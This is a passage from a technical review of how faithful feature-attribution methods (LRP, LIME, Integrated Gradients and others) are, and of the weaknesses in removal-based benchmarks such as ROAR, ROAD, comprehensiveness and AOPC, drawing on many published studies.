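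Jacovi and Goldberg found much the same requirement in the literature on faithfulness. If equal predictions are assumed to mean equal reasoning, then a method is unfaithful when it interprets two models differently even though they make the same decisions. This is a reasonable condition for behavioural faithfulness, but it is wrong for mechanistic faithfulness, because two networks can reach the same decisions through different computations, and correct accounts of those computations must differ.

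### Reading the internals without reporting them correctly

LRP breaks the axiom because it works backwards unit by unit, so its result can depend on how the units are arranged. One common version, the z⁺ rule, divides each unit's share only among the inputs that raised the unit's value.

For network A at (3, 1), the whole score of 3 goes back through the first unit to x₁, so the map is (3, 0). In network B, the first unit contributed 1, which goes back to x₂. The difference unit contributed 2, which goes entirely to x₁ because x₂ lowered that unit's value. The map for B is therefore (2, 1).

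These maps contain some information about the networks' internals, since part of B's answer passed through a unit that takes x₂ as input. The deletion score doesn't reflect this, because both maps rank x₁ first and therefore score the same. Infidelity uses the maps' actual values, not just their ranking, but its average over the three possible removals is also the same, 1/3 for each map on either network.

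Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) show in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that choosing a method that breaks the axiom is not enough to support a mechanistic claim. They built a test called DiFull in which some pixels certainly cannot affect the output. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid, passed each one separately through the network's convolutional layers, and gave each its own classification head (the final layers that turn features into class scores). Each head receives features only from its own photograph, so any credit that an attribution map for that head gives to the other three is an error.

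Rao and colleagues tested VGG19 and ResNet-152, two image classifiers, and measured the share of positive attribution that fell in the correct quarter of the grid. Integrated Gradients and LRP scored nearly perfectly. Grad-CAM did worse when the same class appeared in two corners. Because it averages gradients over the whole grid, it highlights both objects, although only one can influence the score.

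They then changed the network without changing its function. The steps were as follows:

1. Insert an extra linear layer just before the first layer of a classification head.
2. Use most of the new units to pass on exactly what the head received before.
3. Add one unit that sums all the activations from the disconnected photographs, and another that computes the same sum with a minus sign.
4. Connect both of these units to the head with equal weights, so that their contributions cancel.

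The outputs stay the same for every input. But the z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions, so it assigns credit to the unit with the positive sum and ignores the one that cancels it. Suppose the correct photograph contributes 5 to a unit in the head and the two new units contribute 95 and −95. The total is still 5, but the rule splits it 5 to 95, so the correct photograph receives only 0.25. When Rao and colleagues applied this change to VGG19, nearly all the attribution moved to photographs that could not have affected the answer.

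After the change, the network does process those photographs in the extra units, so the LRP map reflects something that happens inside the network. But the map omits the cancellation, which makes it wrong about both the mechanism and the behaviour. A removal benchmark would catch this error, since overwriting the highlighted photographs would leave the output unchanged, though it would miss the equivalent error in a map that happened to rank the pixels well.

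Rao and colleagues designed the extra layer to cause this problem, and they don't suggest that training would produce it. However, a milder form arises in ordinary use. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Before applying LRP, a researcher can merge these layers into their neighbours or replace them with equivalent convolutions. Both methods preserve the network's function, but the choice between them can change how LRP distributes credit among the inputs.

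In the same paper, one method scored well by leaving out part of the computation. In a related grid test where every photograph can influence the output, LRP did best when it gave much more weight to positive contributions than to negative ones. Rao and colleagues think this worked because it preserved the pattern of credit from the last layers back to the image, but they note that the map then omits the negative contributions in between, which are part of what the network computes. They describe DiFull itself as a coarse check that a good method must pass but that doesn't establish correctness, because it doesn't test which pixels matter within the right photograph. More direct tests of the internals have a similar problem, since several different circuits can pass the same test.

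### Getting the best score from outputs alone

If reading the internals were necessary for a high score, the score would at least be indirect evidence of access to them. Zhou and Shah show that it isn't necessary. The search they used to find high-scoring rankings never looks at a weight, an activation or a gradient. It works like this:

1. Try each word in turn as the most important one, run the network on the resulting inputs, and calculate that word's contribution to the metric.
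2. Keep the best 100 candidates.
3. Extend each candidate with every possible second word, and again keep the best 100.
4. Continue until all the words have a place in the ranking.

The sentences averaged 19 words, and 19 words have more than 10¹⁷ possible orders, so checking every ranking would be impossible. The search can avoid this because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are sums with one term for each step down the ranking, so a partial ranking already has a partial score.

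The search targeted comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, where higher is better. The table compares the search with existing methods on the same film-review classifier. Occlusion scores each word by the change in output when only that word is removed.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency | Uses gradients from the network? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 0.720 | No |
| LIME | 0.649 | No |
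| SHAP | 0.578 | No |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.481 | Yes |
| Occlusion | 0.469 | No |
| Input gradients | 0.218 | Yes |
| Random order | 0.006 | No |

The three best results all came from methods that need only the network's outputs. When the search kept only one candidate at each step, it still scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME. The table covers one classifier, so it doesn't show that output-only methods always win, but it does show that a top score is not evidence that a method has extracted anything from the network's internals.

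Zhou and Shah found little sign that the search only exploits quirks of the formula. On average, someone following the search's rankings had to remove 25.2% of the words before the classifier changed its decision, compared with 28.1% for LIME. The search's rankings were also about as robust to slight shuffling as the others. Zhou and Shah recommend the search as an explanation method in its own right, and it seems to be a good way to describe behaviour.

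They argue more generally that any definition of importance can serve as a metric of this kind, and vice versa. For instance, occlusion is guaranteed the best possible result on a metric that measures whether removing the top-ranked word changes the decision, because it ranks words by the size of that effect.

The search could not directly optimise for one of their tests, because the score depends on information about the classifier that only the experimenter has. They altered the training data so that a classifier had to rely on particular words, and checked whether each method ranked those words highly. When the clue was a single inserted word, the search and LIME both found it every time. When the clues were small substitutions throughout the text, such as "a" or "the", the search placed only 60% of the relevant words at the top, slightly below LIME (63%) and SHAP (65%).

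Zhou and Shah did not study ROAR. Searching for the best ROAR ranking would take far more computation, because every candidate ranking would need newly trained networks, but it wouldn't require access to the original network's internals either.

### Trained networks are not arbitrary

A defender of the benchmarks could accept all this and still object that equivalent networks with different internals are only of mathematical interest. Networks come from training, not from a random draw among all those that compute a given function. Perhaps training restricts the internals so much that knowing the behaviour is as good as knowing the mechanism.

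Some recent mathematics supports the objection. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) study when a network's function determines its weights. Reordering the units within a layer never changes the function, and neither does multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number while dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. They prove that almost every ReLU design has a whole region of weight settings in which the function determines the weights, apart from these two kinds of change. For networks in that region, a complete record of the behaviour would in principle reveal the weights to the same extent. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites conditions under which agreement on only some of the inputs is enough.

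In the same paper, however, Grillo and Montúfar also construct regions where the weights can vary continuously without affecting the function, even though no unit is redundant. It is unclear how often trained networks fall into either kind of region. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) estimated this for randomly initialised networks, and its results suggest that extra freedom in the weights becomes more likely with depth and less likely as the width and the number of inputs grow together.

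Subtracting ReLU(−x₁) from network A and ReLU(−x₂) from network B makes them agree on negative inputs too. Their first terms become x₁ and x₂, and both networks then return the larger number for all inputs, though they compute it differently. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes exceptions like this, where several units combine into a single linear function, and treats them as degenerate cases. Training would be unlikely to produce one exactly. The guarantees also assume that the design is known, and *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of equivalent networks with different numbers of layers.

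A bigger problem with the objection is that it concerns the whole function, while a deletion score condenses a few outputs per input into one number. Even where the complete behaviour would determine the mechanism, someone would still have to work it out, and neither an attribution map nor its score identifies the mechanism.

Evidence about what training favours is mixed. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks with two layers of weights and no non-linearity between them. Such a network can have almost any pattern of hidden activations and still compute the same function. They illustrated this by choosing weights that make the hidden activations for the various inputs trace an elephant. They found that requiring the network to tolerate noisy inputs, or to do well on new data, does not restrict it to patterns that reflect the task, but requiring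 it to tolerate noise in its weights does. Simulations with non-linear networks gave consistent results.

If training tends to produce networks that tolerate noise in their weights, then trained networks are a special group, and similar behaviour among them is better evidence of similar internals than the elephant example suggests. But that argument would rest on facts about training and weights, and input-removal benchmarks change only the inputs. In the analysis by Braun and colleagues, robustness to input changes was uninformative about a network's internals.

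*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes how training affected the internal representations of networks that draw the same picture, a symmetrical skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. In one network, the internal representations are symmetrical too. Conventionally trained networks usually develop two uncorrelated but entangled pathways for the skull's two sides. The difference becomes visible when the researchers alter the weights. The example covers only one simple picture, but it shows that ordinary training can produce a familiar output in an unexpected way.

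Jacovi and Goldberg object more generally to arguments from constructed counterexamples. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so they see little value in showing that a method fails on some input. This is a fair response to critics who reject a method over a few bad cases, but it doesn't apply here. A and B have identical scores on every non-negative input, so putting the same score on a finer scale would still not distinguish them.

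### When the implementation does not matter

The axiom's defenders are right for many purposes. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) argues that without implementation invariance, attributions may encode unimportant aspects of a model's structure. The order of the units in a layer is a clear example. A loan applicant has no use for a map that changes when two units are swapped, and wouldn't care whether the lender's software used A's method or B's.

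The difference between A and B matters when someone wants to modify the network or use it outside the range already tested, as with the calculator that looks up products in a table. For the input (−1, −2), where the larger number is −1, the original networks A and B return 0 and 1. Both are wrong, and the user could not have predicted which error to expect from any removal score on non-negative inputs.

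## What can distort a score when the network is not retrained

Removal benchmarks run a network on inputs that it would rarely receive in use, such as a photograph with grey squares or a sentence with missing words. If the output falls, the network may have lost evidence that it relied on, but the drop may also come from distribution shift, a difference between the training and test inputs. Distribution shift can lower the output no matter which parts the experimenter removes, so a large drop doesn't by itself show that a ranking is good. For example, when Hooker and colleagues removed parts of images at random as a control, ResNet-50 lost nearly all of its accuracy without retraining.

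An experimenter can test whether a score reflects the ranking or the removal method by changing one and keeping the other fixed. They can remove the same number of randomly chosen parts of the input by the same method, or remove the same parts by a different method.

### When a network classifies the holes

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs and recorded what ResNet-50 predicted. When they removed a random half of each image, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". In one example, the network misclassified a flatworm whether they removed the most relevant squares, the least relevant ones or a random selection. It predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". A photograph full of black squares looks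 a bit like a crossword, so the network was probably classifying the pattern of blacked-out squares.

A removal test then counted how many of ResNet-50's predictions changed when the top-ranked squares were removed. The test used four maps to rank the squares: ResNet-50's own LIME map, a LIME map from a copy trained from a different random start, a LIME map from a different kind of network, and a random map. Predictions changed at roughly the same rate with all four.

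This result may mean that the test cannot detect a good map, or that LIME's maps are no better than random here, since LIME also blacks out squares to produce them. The test is probably at least part of the problem, because the predictions also changed quickly when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares first.

The same test worked much better on a vision transformer, a network that treats an image as a set of patches. The experimenter can leave patches out instead of painting over them. The transformer's own LIME map now did best, the map from its differently trained copy came second, and the random map changed few predictions. Leaving patches out may not be the only reason for the improvement. Balasubramanian (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, cites findings that vision transformers can keep up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with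 80% of the image blacked out.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) described the same problem for text. If a classifier never saw a mask token in training, its reaction to one depends partly on its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. They compared five ways of replacing words and found that some make inputs more unfamiliar than others do. They also trained classifiers on masked texts, which made them up to 22.9 percentage points more robust to missing words. Comprehensiveness scores were up to 24 points lower for these classifiers, which suggests that unfamiliar masks had inflated the original scores. The difference isn't an exact measure of the inflation, because training on masked texts may also have taught the classifiers to make better use of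 the remaining words.

### How to compare a ranking with random ones

DeYoung and colleagues reported one average score for a random order. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make the comparison separately for every input and turn it into a statistical test. ICE stands for Intervention-Consistent Explanation. They call a way of removing words an operator. The test works like this:

1. Take the words that the attribution map ranks in the top 20%.
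2. Apply an operator to all the other words, and record the network's score for its original prediction.
3. Calculate what share of the original score survives, using the formula below.
4. Pick the same number of words at random, apply the same operator to the rest, and calculate the share again. Do this 50 times.
5. Count how many of the 50 random selections the attribution map beats. This percentage is the win rate.
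6. Average the win rate over many inputs, and repeat everything with a different operator.

The share in step 3 is the normalised score retention:

NSR = [s(r) − s(∅)] / [s(x) − s(∅)]

Here s(x) is the score on the intact text, s(r) is the score when only the chosen words are kept, and s(∅) is the score on an empty input. Suppose a network gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty input 0.50. If keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, the NSR is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. If that is higher than the NSR for 46 of the 50 random selections, the win rate is 92%.

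ICE also calculates a p-value by adding one to the number of random selections that did at least as well as the map's and dividing by 51. In the example it is 5/51, or about 0.098, so even a 92% win rate on one sentence is weak evidence. Very short texts also limit the win rate. The example's five words form only ten pairs, one of which is the map's own choice. A random draw that picks the same pair is a tie, which doesn't count as a win, so even the best pair would win only about 90% of the time. With so few pairs, it would be better to try each of the others once.

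To adapt the procedure to comprehensiveness, the experimenter removes the top-ranked words instead of keeping them, and counts how often this lowers the score more than removing random words does.

Basu and Chakraborty slightly overstate the case when they write that the random comparison cancels the effects of unfamiliar inputs, because the random selections match the map's choice in size but not in arrangement. One method might remove a whole bird while a random selection removes pixels all over the picture, and the network may react differently to the two. A fairer random selection for images would consist of patches similar in size and shape to the regions the method removes.

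### What the ICE study found

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: classifying short film reviews, long film reviews, pairs of sentences, and news articles by topic. They used 500 examples per dataset and ranked words with two attribution methods, one based on gradients and the other on attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words.

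They used two operators: deletion, which removes the unwanted words, and retrieval infill, which replaces them with stretches of text from other examples in the dataset, after filtering out words that give away the label. The table shows some of the win rates. Chance would produce about 50%.

| Model and task | Attribution method | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
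| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs | Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Mistral, news topics | Attention | 51.7% | 42.7% |

The 44-percentage-point gap in the first row is the largest in the study, and it changes which method looks better. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention is slightly ahead of gradients with deletion, but with retrieval infill it is far behind and does worse than chance.

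Most gaps were much smaller. For attention on the three tasks with shorter texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 14 of 21 cases. The median gap there was 1.7 points, and the second-largest was 11.2. On long reviews, retrieval infill gave the higher win rate for four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review damages it severely, while infill preserves its length.

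Neither operator gives the true answer. Retrieval infill may add words with a sentiment of their own, such as "slow", so a low win rate could mean either that the chosen words matter little or that they matter but the added text outweighs them.

With deletion, the win rate was below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method, and 14 of these 18 used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these results "anti-faithful", but most are fairly close to chance. Only two are below 40%, and three are above 48%. The clearest failures are on individual sentences. For "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the gradient method chose the word "a" and lost to every random selection.

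Scores also depended on how many words were kept, how the prompt was worded, and how words were removed. For GPT-2 on German text, gradients did better than attention when the experimenters kept the top 10% of words (54.5% against 47.2%), but much worse when they kept half (42.0% against 66.6%). Rewording the prompt raised GPT-2's win rate for attention on short reviews from 43.4% to 72.7%. Replacing words with placeholder tokens broke GPT-2's outputs, and the win rate for attention fell to about 13%, compared with 60% when words were deleted. Ties might explain part of the drop, since identical broken outputs would count as losses.

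Results again varied by model and operator in the six other languages the study covered. On sentence pairs, three models' win rates had almost no correlation with how well the chosen words matched the words people had marked. Basu and Chakraborty say that ICE tests behavioural faithfulness, not mechanistic faithfulness, which would require examining internal representations.

### Why raw scores are not comparable across networks

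Even without distribution shift, AOPC depends partly on how a network uses its inputs. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear functions of four features:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When every feature equals 1, both functions output 1, and the correct attributions are the coefficients. Removing the features one at a time, largest coefficient first, lowers f₁ by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which averages 0.75. It lowers f₂ by a total of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. (Edin and colleagues leave out the zero for the intact input.) Both explanations are correct, but the one for f₂ scores higher because f₂ relies mostly on one feature.

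Interactions between features can have an even larger effect. Suppose a network outputs 0.7 if x₁ or x₂ is present, plus 0.3 if x₃ or x₄ is present. The best possible ranking of these features has an AOPC of 0.60, because removing x₁ does nothing until x₂ is gone too. If the network instead needs both features in each pair, removing either one eliminates that pair's contribution, and even the worst possible ranking scores 0.65, higher than the best ranking for the first network.

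Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each score between the lowest and highest that any ranking could get on the same network and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

For short texts, trying every removal order gives the lowest and highest possible scores. For longer texts, a search based on Zhou and Shah's finds them. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so an AOPC of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second.

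Normalisation often changed which network seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it mostly preserved the order of attribution methods within a network. On a dataset of news articles, the rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was 0.25 for networks and 0.90 for methods. The difference was usually smaller on other datasets, and for sufficiency on sentence pairs, the correlation was higher for networks than for methods.

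On a single input, every method's score goes through the same subtraction and division, so the order of the methods can't change. It can change only when scores are averaged over many inputs, because each input has its own limits and so its own subtraction and division.

Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that compared AOPC across networks. One, by Hase and colleagues, reported a 24-point fall in comprehensiveness, which may partly reflect different limits in the retrained classifiers.

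The correction takes a lot of computation. For BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, it took about a minute for a text with 100 features and ten minutes for one with 512 tokens. The news articles needed a search 200 times as wide as the other datasets did. Normalisation also does not remove distribution shift, because both limits come from running the network on the same kind of altered text.

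### When methods keep different amounts of text

Some benchmarks use the attribution numbers to decide how much of the input to remove, which can make comparisons unfair even on the same network. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two "soft" metrics for decoder-only models, such as Llama and Mistral, which write text one token at a time.

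Soft sufficiency treats each word's attribution score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping the word. The experimenter keeps a word with a score of 0.8 80% of the time and otherwise replaces its input vector with zeros. Soft comprehensiveness treats the score as the probability of removing the word instead. Both measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

A method that assigns larger attribution values keeps more words, which can raise its score. On long film reviews with Llama, random attributions kept 80 words on average, Integrated Gradients kept 18, and Value Zeroing kept 8. Random attributions scored 0.132 on soft sufficiency, where higher is better, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.089. The random attributions did better largely because they left more of the review intact.

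Huang and Chan's correction raises every attribution number to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The first method would keep 1.2 words on average and the second 2. For a target of one half, the first method needs α = 0.5, which takes the square root of each number and produces exactly the second method's scores. The two methods now get the same result. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the curve.

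After the correction, random attributions had the lowest average on soft sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral, but on soft comprehensiveness they still beat at least two real methods with each model. On short film reviews with Llama, most methods beat random attributions only when the target was above one half, and the reason is unclear. An independent comparison would be useful because the same paper introduces Grad-ELLM, the attribution method with the best average on corrected soft comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that zeroed word vectors may still differ from anything in natural text.

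### Raising the score without better explanations

Distribution shift also makes it possible to raise a score on purpose. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency without changing the network's predictions or the explanations on ordinary texts. Their trick relies on the fact that a text with words missing is easy to recognise:

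1. Take a trained classifier and an attribution method, and produce explanations for the training texts.
2. Train a second network, the detector, to recognise whether a text is intact, consists only of explanation words, or has lost its explanation words. The detector also has to recognise which label the explanation was for.
3. If the text is intact, pass it to the original classifier.
4. If only the explanation words remain, output full confidence in the label.
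5. If the explanation words are missing, output zero confidence in the label.

The table shows comprehensiveness on film reviews before and after the detector was added. In both cases, the explanation was the top 10% of words.

| Explanation | Original classifier | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |

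The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 92.4 throughout. Random words scored much higher with the detector than LIME did without it, and the ranking of the three real methods reversed. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the explanation words.

Adding the detector creates a different network, which does depend on the explanation words when some words are missing. The trick doesn't help anyone comparing attribution methods on a fixed network, but it is a serious problem when researchers compare networks or train one to have more faithful explanations. Training that rewards comprehensiveness could unintentionally lead to a similar solution by teaching the network to respond to missing words.

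Hsia and colleagues argue that a benchmark should reward useful progress even when people try hard to raise the score, and that comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't meet this standard. They think some benchmarks are exceptions to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. Lowering the error rate on ImageNet, for example, required real advances in computer vision.

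They also raised scores on EVAL-X, a test that feeds explanations to a separate network trained on randomly masked texts. For each review, they took the classifier's predicted label and picked the ten words most typical of that label in the training data. EVAL-X recovered the correct label from these words 83.7% of the time, compared with 92.5% accuracy for the classifier on the full reviews. The words indicate the predicted label without showing what the classifier based it on, so training the separate network on masked texts doesn't stop people from gaming the score.

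### Remedies and their limits

Replacing removed parts with something realistic reduces distribution shift, but a good replacement can restore the evidence that the experimenter meant to remove. For example, a language model filling the gap in "a gorgeous, witty, ___ movie" will probably insert another positive word, so the score will barely move even if the original word mattered.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoid this by filling the gaps with words meant to change the prediction. They mask the 10% of words that the attribution method ranks highest and ask a second language model, the editor, to fill them in so that the prediction flips. If it doesn't flip, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. An attribution method does well if the editor needs to change few words.

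To check how natural the altered texts were, they counted how many were less likely under the tested model than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of the language model Gemma trained to follow instructions, the share was 93% to almost 100% for texts with mask or "unknown" tokens, 20% to 81% for texts with deleted words, and 1% to 11% for texts changed by the three editors. The rankings of attribution methods for this model were also similar across the three editors, but not across the other kinds of replacement.

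For a version of Gemma trained to classify film reviews, fewer than 3% of texts counted as unnatural with any replacement, even mask tokens. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this as evidence that this model handles damaged text better. But they also cite evidence that such training makes a model worse at detecting unusual text, so the figure may be low partly because the check no longer works.

Counterfactual edits also test something slightly different from removal. An editor can turn "a gorgeous movie" into "hardly gorgeous movie" by changing only the first word, so a method that ranked "a" highest would get credit even though "a" had no influence on the original answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that editors may exploit shortcuts in the model they are testing, and Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that language models may respond to hidden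 patterns in machine-written text.

Using several operators is a good precaution because a result that appears with only one may come from that operator, but two operators can also share a flaw. Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between operators as strong evidence of faithfulness. They found that deletion and retrieval infill agreed on four sentences where the gradient method had clearly chosen the wrong word. Their examples of correct attributions are less convincing, since the main evidence for their correctness is their high win rates.

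Training a network to accept masked inputs, or retraining it after removal, makes the altered inputs more familiar but changes the network under study.

Some small drops accurately reflect how the model answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may ignore the text and answer from what it already knows, and may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one has been removed. If an attribution map credited those words, the unchanged answer is evidence against the map.

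## What can distort a score when the network is retrained

Retraining adapts a network to images with holes in them, which removes most of the distribution shift. It also lets the network learn from anything in the altered images, including clues that the original network never used. ROAR scores an attribution map by the retrained network's accuracy, and lower accuracy counts as a better result for the map. Changes in accuracy that are unrelated to the original network therefore distort the score.

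### When the hole gives away the answer

Suppose a network is trained to classify pictures by whether an object is in the left or right half. A good attribution map highlights the object, so ROAR deletes it. This leaves a hole where the object was, and a retrained network can get every answer right by locating the hole. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives the map a bad score. Rong and colleagues use this example to explain what they call class information leakage. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already noted that the positions of missing pixels give the retrained network additional cues.

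Rong and colleagues analyse the leak with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before seeing X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. If half the photographs show kingfishers and half show herons, a clue that always reveals the species carries 1 bit, a clue that is right 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits, and an unrelated clue carries 0 bits.

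Write C for the class, M for the mask (the pattern of removed pixels) and x′ for the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is the information about the class that a retrained network could use. The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The third is what the mask would add once the altered image is known. It is close to zero when every removed pixel has the same replacement value, because the mask is then easy to recover from the image. In the left-or-right example, the three terms are 0, 1 and 0, so the altered image still contains the full bit even though the pixels add nothing.

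The leak can be large. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022), the preprint of their ROAD paper, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

ROAD reduces the leak by making the filled-in pixels hard to detect. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids it by choosing masks independently of the image and its class, so I(C; M) is zero.

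### Why blurring a map cannot add information about the network

Song and colleagues examined a different problem by blurring finished attribution maps and checking whether the ROAR scores improved. They first posted their paper in 2023 and revised it for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2026.

Blurring uses only the sharp map, not the network, so the blurred map can't contain any information about the network that the sharp map lacks. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, the result that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

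To apply the inequality, Song and colleagues write A for the original map, Ã for the processed map, X for the image, and Z for the network together with the choice of attribution method. They prove that

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Conditioning on X keeps the image fixed. Since a map depends on both the image and the network, this is meant to isolate how much the map reveals about the network. Z includes the attribution method, so a loss of information could just mean that it has become harder to tell which method produced the map. However, the same proof works if Z is the network alone.

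### A two-pixel example

Song and colleagues then prove that a ROAR score can improve while the information about Z falls to zero. Their example uses images with two independent pixels, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is the value of the first pixel, so the second is irrelevant. Z is equally likely to be 1 or 2 and stands for the pixel that the network or the attribution method treats as important. The map is (2, 1) when Z is 1 and (1, 2) when Z is 2.

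ROAR removes the higher-ranked pixel by setting it to 0. When Z is 1, this deletes the label. When Z is 2, the label remains, but the retrained network receives only the pixels and can't always determine which one was removed.

The processing step replaces any map (a₁, a₂) with (a₁ + a₂, a₁ + a₂ − ε), where ε is a small positive number. The two values in each original map add up to 3, so the result is always (3, 3 − ε), and ROAR always removes the first pixel.

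| | Original maps | Processed maps |
|---|---|---|
| Information about Z in the map | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about the label in the altered image | 0.34 bits | 0 bits |
| Best possible accuracy after retraining | 75% | 50% |

The processed maps get the best possible ROAR score even though they are identical for every network. They get it because the processing rule happens to rank the label's pixel first. If it ranked the second pixel first, accuracy would rise to 100%, the worst possible score. The example therefore shows that the problem can occur, but not that it is common.

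It also shows how ROAR can penalise a correct map. If Z is the pixel a network relies on, then (1, 2) correctly describes a bad network that relies on the irrelevant pixel. The processing replaces this map with a false one, and the score improves.

### The blurring experiments

Song and colleagues checked whether this happens with real images, using CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CUB-200 (photographs of 200 bird species). They tested nine kinds of map, mostly attribution maps with squared values, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. This gave 81 comparisons, each based on averages over five trials.

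They processed the maps in two ways. A Gaussian filter replaces each number with a weighted average of the numbers around it, and max-pooling replaces each number with the largest one in the surrounding 3 × 3 square. The table shows how often each method improved the score.

| Benchmark | Gaussian filter | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

These counts don't show how large the improvements were, and some were small. The 81 comparisons also aren't independent, since many share a dataset and an attribution method. Still, improvements in more than 90% of cases are hard to attribute to chance. The effect was strongest on the bird photographs. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already coarse and blurring changes them little.

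Song and colleagues suspected that the benchmarks favour large connected holes. They tested this on CUB-200 with two kinds of random mask, scattered pixels and a single rectangle, neither of which contains any information about a network. The table gives the accuracy after retraining.

| Share of image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
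| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

With half of the image removed, the rectangle scored 43 percentage points better. When scattered pixels are missing, the neighbouring pixels show roughly what was there, but a rectangle can cover the whole bird.

This may help explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, did so well in the ROAR tests by Hooker and colleagues. The random control in those tests removed scattered pixels, and random rectangles might have been much harder to beat.

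Song and colleagues also measured the total variation of each mask, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This total is low for a mask with a few large holes and high for one with many small ones. Across attribution methods, masks with lower total variation led to lower accuracy. A straight line accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. This correlation alone doesn't show that smoothness causes good scores, since better methods might also produce smoother maps. The blurring experiments are stronger evidence because they compare each map with a blurred copy of itself.

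### Whether blurred maps deserve their better scores

Blurring can make an attribution map more accurate without adding information. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels have a true importance of 1, nine pixels elsewhere have a true importance of 0, and the attribution method adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each pixel. If we take one pixel from each group, the map ranks them correctly 76% of the time. If we first average the values within each group, the ranking is correct 98% of the time.

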